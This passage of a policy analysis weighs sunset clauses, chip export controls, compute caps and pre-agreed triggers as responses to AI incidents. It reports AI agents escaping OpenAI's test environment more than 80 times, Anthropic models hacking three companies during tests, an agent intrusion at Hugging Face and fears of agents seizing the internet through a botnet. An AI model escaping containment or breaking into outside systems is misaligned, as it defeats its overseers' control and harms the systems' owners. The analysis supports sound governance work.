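Regular review has helped the nuclear suppliers keep their lists current. They added no dual-use goods during the years when the full group did not meet, but they have updated the lists regularly since annual meetings began in 1992. The American rules on pathogen laboratories also require regular review. Congress wrote the main duties into law, but the agencies must review the list of microbes at least every two years. The duties therefore stay stable, while officials can correct the details without a vote in Congress.

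The chemical program is the strongest evidence that deadlines don't always help. A sunset clause lets opponents end a rule by blocking a vote to renew it, instead of having to win a vote to repeal it. The satellite companies had no such option because their law had no expiry date, and bills to loosen it failed in 2000 and 2001. Because Congress finds it hard to pass anything, the satellite controls stayed in place and the chemical ones lapsed.

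However, many expiry dates have little effect. *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, 2022) examines emergency laws on terrorism and COVID-19 and finds that legislatures usually renew them or make them permanent. It also cites an international study by the legal scholar John Finn, which found that it is extremely rare for anti-terrorism laws to expire. Sixteen sections of the USA PATRIOT Act were due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress reauthorized the Act several times after very little evaluation.

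The reviews before renewal were often brief. In Britain, only 13 members of Parliament attended the first debate, in 2006, on renewing a law that let ministers restrict terrorism suspects' movements. A committee later spent 32 minutes on whether to extend the law that replaced it for five years. An expiry date can even reduce scrutiny at the start, because legislators with doubts accept a bill expecting to examine it properly later.

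Finn argues against judging sunset clauses by how many laws expire, because a legislature may have good reasons to renew one. A better test is whether the deadline produced new information and a serious debate. Many of the British renewals failed that test, even if Parliament was right to extend the laws.

Police powers survive their deadlines, but a chemical security program did not, and the reason is not obvious. One possible reason is that police and intelligence agencies use their powers and want to keep them, while the chemical program imposed costs on businesses. A politician who lets a surveillance power lapse also risks blame for the next attack. Export controls impose costs on businesses too, but politicians also fear blame for letting them lapse, so neither record is a reliable guide to whether export controls will last.

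Sunset clauses also threaten regulations more than spending programs. Congress can keep funding a program after its authorization expires. The National Taxpayers Union's *Reform Legislation Would Help Sunset Outdated Federal Programs* cites a Congressional Budget Office finding that $500 billion of federal spending in 2025 went to such programs, including one whose authorization expired in 1980. But an agency cannot enforce a duty on private companies once its legal authority has expired.

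Short extensions can also discourage investment. A US law protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats, but a stopgap measure keeps it in force only until December 11, 2026. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, reports that banks, utilities and other industries want the protections extended through 2035. A company has little reason to build a system for sharing such information while the protection could end within weeks.

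American states have used sunset laws since the 1970s, which gives researchers many more cases. Jones and Quandt, in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, conclude that they work best when the threat of expiry is credible and renewal takes a deliberate decision. The study compared states from 1963 to 2022, according to the Cicero Institute's *Do Sunset Laws Actually Work?* Quandt works for the institute, and the study assessed whether the laws made government leaner and more efficient rather than whether they improved security. Molloy and colleagues mention an older survey in which 12 states had given up their sunset reviews, partly because of the expense and heavy lobbying.

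Patashnik advises people who want a policy to survive to put short deadlines on programs that will quickly win strong defenders. He recommends that programs with scattered beneficiaries run for at least ten years, because they need longer to become established. Most dual-use controls belong in the second group. A legislator who worries more about abuse would do the opposite and put the shortest deadlines on the powers that officials will most want to keep.

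### Durability and merit

The satellite controls lasted about 15 years, but that is poor evidence that they were good policy. By 2011 officials were approving nearly all sales of satellite parts to friendly countries, but they could not drop the license requirement without Congress. The restrictions on China had a better security case, and Congress kept them.

A response that ends early can still be sound if waiting to act risks irreversible harm and officials use the time to learn what they need to know. The June 2026 order partly met the second condition, since Anthropic repaired its safeguards and government researchers tested them. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reports that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions after reviewing the national security concerns. The case for urgency was much weaker, because other models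 could find the same flaws. If Amazon's method had exposed all of Mythos's abilities, 18 days offline for a repair would have been reasonable.

A quick reversal can also improve policy, as it did when the Commerce Department dropped its 2015 draft rule on hacking tools. If Congress had put the same wording in a statute, security researchers might have had to work around it for as long as the satellite companies had to work around theirs.

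### How much 12 cases can support

The six proposed causes, each either present or absent, can combine in 64 ways, but the table has only 12 cases, so several different explanations could fit all of them equally well. The cases are also ones that people already discuss, so they may not be typical. Anyone who now judges whether a list was "narrow" or a group "gained" also knows whether the response lasted, which could influence that judgment.

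The responses are also not independent of each other. The United States took part in almost all of them, and the first American list of dangerous microbes came from the Australia Group. Some responses are too new to judge. The November 2026 chip rule has not been reversed, but it is less than three weeks old.

Two findings still hold if any one case is left out. The first is that a rule can stay in force without working. The ammonium nitrate law is one example, and others are the nuclear suppliers' dormant years and the radioactive cloud of 2017 that no government reported. The second is that buyers can turn to suppliers outside a control, as they did in several unrelated cases. European companies replaced American satellite parts, Khan's partners moved their work to Malaysia and Dubai, and governments bought spyware from Israel, which does not belong to Wassenaar.

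The argument for narrow rules is weaker because it rests mainly on two examples, satellites and hacking tools. Among these cases, the evidence that organized winners protect a rule comes almost entirely from satellites. Patashnik's airline and pollution cases provide independent support, but they involve domestic reforms with no foreign buyer.

The chemical program is the only evidence that an expiry date can end a useful control. The main other evidence on expiry dates is the anti-terrorism laws, which legislatures nearly always renewed.

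## The argument for restricting chips and computing power after an AI incident

Many proposals for a strong response to an AI incident target compute, because officials can find chips much more easily than copied files or ideas. Sastry and colleagues (2024) made the best-known early case for this approach in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms because large data centers are hard to hide, officials can count chips and keep them from a buyer, and only a few companies make the best chips.

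An argument for restricting compute after an incident needs seven claims:

1. The incident reveals a danger that will continue.
2. The danger depends on large amounts of compute.
3. Governments can detect, count and withhold compute.
4. Withholding it would make another incident less likely.
5. Substitutes would arrive slowly.
6. The cost is acceptable.
7. The political chance to act may not return.

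If the claims were independent and each was 80% likely, the chance that all seven were true would be only about 21%. Most are matters of degree, so a restriction could still be worthwhile if one claim were only half right. But an advocate has to defend all of them, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

### Will the danger continue?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) treated the Hugging Face intrusion as a warning about the whole industry, and pointed out that less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic. The intrusion injured nobody and did little economic damage, but he argued that more capable agents with the same faults could cause a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

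The case for restricting compute is weaker if engineers can fix such faults without it. OpenAI's test environment had gaps, and a better one might have contained the agents. But fixing gaps may not be enough if each new model finds some that earlier models missed. OpenAI counted more than 80 losses of control, so the problem seems to recur, though some of those cases may have been trivial. The June jailbreak is a much weaker reason to restrict compute, because other models could already find the same flaws.

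### How much compute does a dangerous model need?

AI companies' spending is the simplest evidence that compute matters. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a note by Josh You for the research group Epoch AI, reports that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that money pays for answering customers' questions rather than building better models.

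Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, considers only research. In the model he uses, the speed of software progress is proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is research labor, by humans or AI, and C is the compute available for experiments. Halving the compute would slow progress by about 27% (0.5^0.45 ≈ 0.73). METR, which evaluates AI models, had attributed 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to help from AI. After accounting for the growth in research compute, Tadepalli puts that share below 50% and concludes that this favors rules restricting such compute.

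A disclosure by Anthropic on December 4, 2026 complicated the argument for restricting computing power. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reported that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

Kaplan also argued that models can improve a great deal with almost no change in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. A model's pretraining "loss" measures how badly it predicts. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had nearly identical losses of about 0.90, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index. The improvement came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for good results. Caputo (2025) had already warned in *Governing AI Beyond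 the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were basing AI laws on the scale of pretraining just as companies turned to other methods.

But reinforcement learning also takes compute, and Kaplan's figure covers the training of individual models, not the experiments that led to them. His disclosure therefore weakens the case for limiting single training runs more than the case for limiting a company's total research compute.

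In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum discussion among people who favor international agreements on AI, the user backslashN called the news "really bad" for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Another user, Vladimir_Nesov, replied that Anthropic's statement covered only "most" models, so its most capable ones may have used more compute. He guessed that a model as good as Fable 5 would still take about 10^26 operations with the newest methods.

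### How quickly a compute threshold goes out of date

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed to train a model to a fixed capability falls about sixfold each year. The paper combines the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale. Within families of Meta's Llama models trained with the same method at several sizes, capability rose by an average of 0.168 units each time compute grew by a factor of e, or about 2.7. The best models from all developers also gained 0.297 units a year that extra compute could not explain. Achieving that yearly gain through compute alone would take about six times as much compute, since e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6.

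At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^26 ÷ 6², or about 2.8 × 10^24 operations, in two years. A developer who now needs about 32,000 H200 chips for three months would then need about 880. A data center just below the November 2026 rule's limit of about 760 H200s would need about ten years to reach that capability today, but three and a half months by then.

Chips also get cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year. Together with a sixfold gain in efficiency a year, this would cut the cost of a $100 million training run to about $1.6 million in two years.

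The sixfold figure is very uncertain. The central estimates for the three Llama families are fourfold, fivefold and twentyfold, and the full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses an older estimate of threefold, and the choice of figure makes a large difference after two years.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed in two years | H200 chips needed for three months |
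|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 32,000 |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,500 |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^24 | 880 |
| 20-fold | 2.5 × 10^23 | 80 |
| 50-fold | 4 × 10^22 | 13 |

Ho and colleagues also assumed, without the data to test it, that efficiency improves at the same rate for small and large models. The rate may have changed since they wrote. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. However, Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that improvement on measures of capability did not speed up as much, and that researchers disagree about why.

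IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says Anthropic has recommended a lower threshold of 10^25 operations since June. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a tenfold cut in the threshold would cover the same capability for about 15 months before it fell below the threshold again. To keep covering it, officials would have to cut the threshold to a sixth of its level every year, and each cut would bring in more harmless models.

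The Chinese report also quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. He also says that Anthropic does not know how much compute its rivals use, so it is unclear how he could know this about OpenAI's models. His broader advice to consider what a model can do as well as its training compute does not depend on that example. Officials could use a compute threshold to decide which models to test, and base any restriction on the results.

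### American chip controls from 2022 to 2026

The US controls on AI chips are the best test of whether a government can withhold computing power. The first industry-wide rules came on October 7, 2022, without a dramatic incident. The Biden administration barred sales to China of the chips most useful for AI and restricted equipment and software for making advanced chips.

The first version of the US chip export controls covered a chip only if it exceeded limits on both how fast it computed and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections on two of its best chips and sold them to China as the A800 and H800. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the connection test, which stopped those sales. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had much less computing power but enough memory to run trained models well.

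In January 2025 the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion extended the controls to most of the world. It let 18 close allies buy freely and kept the ban on China. Most other countries, including friendly ones such as Poland and Switzerland, could import roughly 50,000 advanced chips each through 2027, plus more for companies that met American security conditions. Supporters wanted to stop chips from reaching China through third countries. Nvidia objected that the caps would drive customers to foreign competitors. The Trump administration abandoned the framework two days before companies had to comply.

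The same administration changed its mind about sales to China more than once. In April 2025 it required a license for the H20, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion. In July it said it would grant the licenses, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the US government 15% of its revenue from these sales. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing performance, in return for a 25% share, and the licensing terms of January 2026 followed.

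These reversals make the controls hard to evaluate, because no version lasted two years. They also show that a government able to withhold chips may not keep doing so. Nvidia's lost sales and the trade negotiations with China gave officials reasons to ease the controls, and the executive branch could do so without a vote in Congress.

Smuggling further weakens the claim that governments can count and withhold chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave a central estimate of 140,000 AI chips smuggled into China in 2024, within a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. SemiAnalysis's later estimate, equivalent to roughly a million H200s, is much higher. Officials can count chips as they leave a factory, but they can easily lose track of them after a few resales. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement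 Questions Remain* (2026) adds that the November 2026 rule leaves unclear how anyone will measure enforcement's success.

### Did the controls slow Chinese developers?

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that three years of tightening restrictions failed to open a lasting gap between American and Chinese AI. They write that the gap narrowed and that DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and other Chinese models came close to the frontier at a fraction of the cost. They suspect the controls even helped Chinese developers by forcing them to become efficient and self-sufficient.

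DeepSeek's V3, the basis for a model that alarmed American investors in January 2025, supports part of this argument. Its developers reported using only 2,048 H800 chips, and training took about 3 × 10^24 operations. But Nvidia could legally sell the H800 until October 2023, so V3 shows what a skilled team could do with chips that the first controls did not cover. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that bans on advanced chips were a bigger problem for his company than money.

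The narrowing gap also does not show that the controls had no effect, because Chinese developers might have caught up even faster without them. Smuggling, despite its legal risks, and the rush to reserve foreign chips in November 2026 suggest that these developers still wanted more compute than they could get at home.

Graylin and Rosenwasser report that China discouraged its developers from buying the H200 so that they would buy Chinese chips, although the ones available were worse. They take this as a sign that China is not racing to build the most capable AI as fast as possible. It could also mean that Beijing expects future American restrictions and accepts slower progress now to avoid depending on American chips. If so, the controls may have slowed Chinese AI in the short term while helping China's chip industry.

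The controls probably made training more expensive for Chinese companies and limited how many models they could train and serve. Nobody has shown how many months of progress they lost as a result. An estimate would require reliable figures on the chips each developer used, including smuggled and rented ones, and developers have strong reasons to keep those figures secret.

### Would limits on compute have prevented the incident?

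A restriction can slow AI development in general but do nothing about the kind of incident that prompted it. The table lists what would have happened in five kinds of incident if a government had already imposed each restriction. "Remote access" includes access to rented chips and to running models.

| Incident | Export controls on chips | Limits on remote access | Domestic compute cap | Release review |
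|---|---|---|---|---|
| A foreigner misuses an American model | No help, since the attacker needs only an account | Might help if the developer can verify users | Helps only by delaying the model | Might lead to better safeguards |
| Somebody finds a jailbreak | No help | Stops only the users it shuts out | Helps only by delaying the model | Might find it first |
| A thief steals model weights | Small help, if the thief wants to run many copies | Small help, if the thief rents chips | Helps only by delaying the model | No help, unless it checks security before the theft |
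| A model escapes from a domestic laboratory | No help | No help | Might help by delaying the model | Little help, since tests come before release |
| Somebody misuses open weights | Might delay a foreign developer's model | Might delay a foreign developer's model | Might delay a domestic developer's model | Could block publication by a domestic developer |

Release review has the widest reach, but it failed in two of the 2026 cases. Officials tested Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol before release, but they did not find Fable's jailbreak or prevent GPT-5.6 Sol's escape. A review of how GPT-5.6 Sol answered users would not have checked whether OpenAI's test environment could contain it. Review would matter most for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them once they are published, but the unpublished American review framework covers only closed models.

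Limits on compute do little to stop people from using a model that already exists, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. Eight H200 chips have 1,128 gigabytes of memory, so someone who stole the model could run a copy on a single server. Export controls might prevent the thief from running 10,000 copies, but not from using one to plan an attack.

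Advocates of compute limits can accept most of this. They worry mainly about the next model, which could do more damage in a similar incident. In their view, a cap would give developers time to fix the fault before they build something more capable. That is a reasonable defense, but it turns the cap into a general slowdown, and the incident is only the reason for starting it. Its advocates should be able to say what developers would do with the extra time.

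### Substitutes, costs and the political moment

New chip suppliers would probably emerge slowly. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and a competitor would need many years to match them, whereas satellite parts were much easier to copy. Sastry and colleagues report the concern that export controls would speed up China's efforts to make its own chips, but also cite the reply that China was already trying to before October 2022.

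A developer denied chips can make up for them faster with better algorithms than with new chip factories. A sixfold gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect on what it can train as having six times as many chips, and customs controls can't stop ideas from crossing borders. Chip restrictions may also slow these gains, since researchers need compute to test their ideas, but a developer can learn from what others publish.

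The drawbacks depend on what the government restricts. A ban on selling chips costs manufacturers revenue and can provoke retaliation. China responded to the first American controls by restricting exports of raw materials for chipmaking, and Graylin and Rosenwasser put its share of rare earth refining at about 90%. Requiring a license for large amounts of compute could entrench the biggest AI companies, which can afford lawyers and compliance staff. A cap on research would harm existing customers less but delay future benefits. Amodei, who now favors a slowdown, writes that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later.

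Those who want to act immediately fear that the political opportunity will pass. Consistent with this fear, Congress took no further action on the FRONTIER Act in the months after the Hugging Face intrusion. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) describes chip controls as one of several policies that keep options open and prepare for a fast reaction later. A government that has let 100,000 chips leave the country cannot easily get them back after an incident.

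The history of chip controls gives less support to the claim that a missed chance to restrict AI may not return. The United States issued its first industry-wide restrictions on AI chip sales to China in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released and without a disaster to prompt them, and it tightened them a year later. The risk of missing a chance seems greater for domestic caps on computing power, which probably need a new law, than for chip exports, which the Commerce Department can restrict at any time. A government can therefore wait for evidence before it changes export rules, but it has more reason to prepare legislation early.

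### Chip location checks

The Chip Security Act, introduced in both chambers of Congress in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of exported AI chips, making it harder to lose track of them after a sale. For example, a trusted server could send a signal to a chip and time the coded reply, which only that chip can produce. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay would set a maximum distance between the chip and the server. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometers from Singapore, so a signal needs at least 25 milliseconds for the round trip. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 20 milliseconds cannot be in Shanghai.

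A slow answer proves much less, because the network may be congested. Smugglers could also disconnect a chip or extract its secret code, although a chip that stops answering would give investigators a reason to visit. The check doesn't show who is using the chip, so a Malaysian data center could pass it while renting all its chips to a restricted customer.

Supporters say location checks would let the government sell more chips abroad with less risk. Nvidia has objected to building "kill switches" and hidden access into its chips, arguing that hackers could exploit them. That objection is stronger against a remote shutdown than against a location check, which doesn't need the ability to turn a chip off. But foreign buyers may doubt that a location check is all a chip contains. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged back doors in its H20 chip, and Beijing could use a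 mandatory check as another reason to tell companies to buy Chinese chips.

### Caps on training and research

A domestic cap could limit the size of a single training run, but recent evidence on efficiency favors limiting research as a whole. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log everything their chips do and publish the share that goes to improving AI capabilities. In their example, a cap reduces that share from 66% to 20%, while 51% goes to serving customers. Tadepalli's formula suggests such a cut would slow software progress by about 42% if research labor stayed the same. The effect could be larger because AI models that run on the same restricted chips now do much of that labor.

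This proposal requires distinguishing research that improves capabilities from other work. A company could describe an experiment as safety research or product development even if it mostly made the next model stronger. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, prefer to count doubtful cases as capabilities work. This would include some harmless research, but they think missing real capabilities work would be worse. The simplest rule would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work, but that would discourage safety research too.

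Dean and Larsen acknowledge that their basic method cannot reliably verify a slowdown if companies try to cheat. With stronger audits, they think they could limit the error to about 6%. Inspectors would need extensive access to company records, so the method suits a few large American developers better than rivals abroad who refuse inspection.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the AI industry should police itself, and notes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race when he proposed to slow it. A leader could benefit from limits that keep competitors from catching up. Anthropic's support for a 10^25 threshold is some evidence against this motive, since McCandlish expects the threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers. But Anthropic also supports controls on exports to its Chinese competitors, and these controls cost it much less than they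 cost Nvidia.

### International pauses

In 2023 an open letter asked AI developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but they did not. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because those models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He now wants to slow down, since researchers could learn a great deal from current models. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and wants the United States to keep its export controls while it seeks agreement with China on safety. His proposals for legislation include speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement.

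Advocates of a halt want an international agreement so that no country has to stop alone. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests that nobody should be able to own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without monitoring. Eight such chips would take about 1,000 years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. If efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, they could reach the same capability in about 28 years if the run started two years from now, or in about nine months if it started four years from now. A halt would probably slow these efficiency gains by depriving researchers of compute for experiments, but nobody knows by how much.

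*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that inspectors would have to monitor either a large amount of compute from the start or a growing amount over time. In the forum discussion of Anthropic's figures, one user reasoned that secret projects would be easier than planners had assumed, so a pause could not last as long. A short pause could still be useful, but governments should decide beforehand what they want to achieve during it.

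The United States and China have so far agreed on much less. In his November essay, Amodei welcomes the steps the White House took in September to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline resembles the agreement after Chernobyl more than a limit on development, and it does not require either country to let inspectors count its chips.

### Triggers agreed in advance

Governments and companies could also agree on restrictions before an incident and specify what would trigger them. Officials would then not have to write the rules in the anxious days afterward, when they may be focused on one company or country.

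The most detailed recent proposal is in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, where OpenAI's chief scientist suggests that developers agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements (Pachocki, 2026). They would not cross a limit until they reached a stated milestone in monitoring AI, such as a replacement for today's tools that read a model's written reasoning. Because the condition for continuing would be explicit, nobody would have to negotiate the end of the pause after it began.

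Critics mostly object to how the limit would be measured. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) explains that Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's do, which makes each piece easier to predict. A simple comparison would therefore show Anthropic closer to the limit than it was. A more serious problem is that, in Kaplan's data, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but was less capable, so a limit on loss alone could have blocked GPT-4.5 and let o3 through. Such a limit could also push developers toward heavier reinforcement learning, which may be less safe.

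In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover argue that a simple limit on loss would still be good, though weaker than other ways of slowing AI, partly because developers could manipulate the measure. Kaplan would instead use tests of the finished model's capabilities and its ability to evade monitoring, along with a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Evaluators based inside each company would check the results. These measures track the danger more directly than loss or compute do, but they are harder to define and compare.

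Pachocki's proposal would take effect when models reach a certain level, whether or not anything had gone wrong. A law could instead apply only after an incident. For example, if a developer's AI agents broke into outside systems, the law could require the developer to stop using the model behind them for research until independent evaluators had checked the repair or 45 days had passed, whichever came first. This rule would have applied to OpenAI in July and also to Anthropic, whose models had hacked three companies during tests, so neither company could have complained that officials had singled it out.

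A law like that would give developers a reason to overlook or hide incidents, so it would need strong monitoring and perhaps a shorter stoppage for those who report promptly. It would also need a sensible threshold, because if each of OpenAI's more than 80 losses of control had caused a 45-day stoppage, the company could hardly have used its models at all. Legislators may also fail to foresee which details will matter. The AI Kill Switch Act, drafted before anyone outside OpenAI knew what its models had done, excluded incidents during structured testing.
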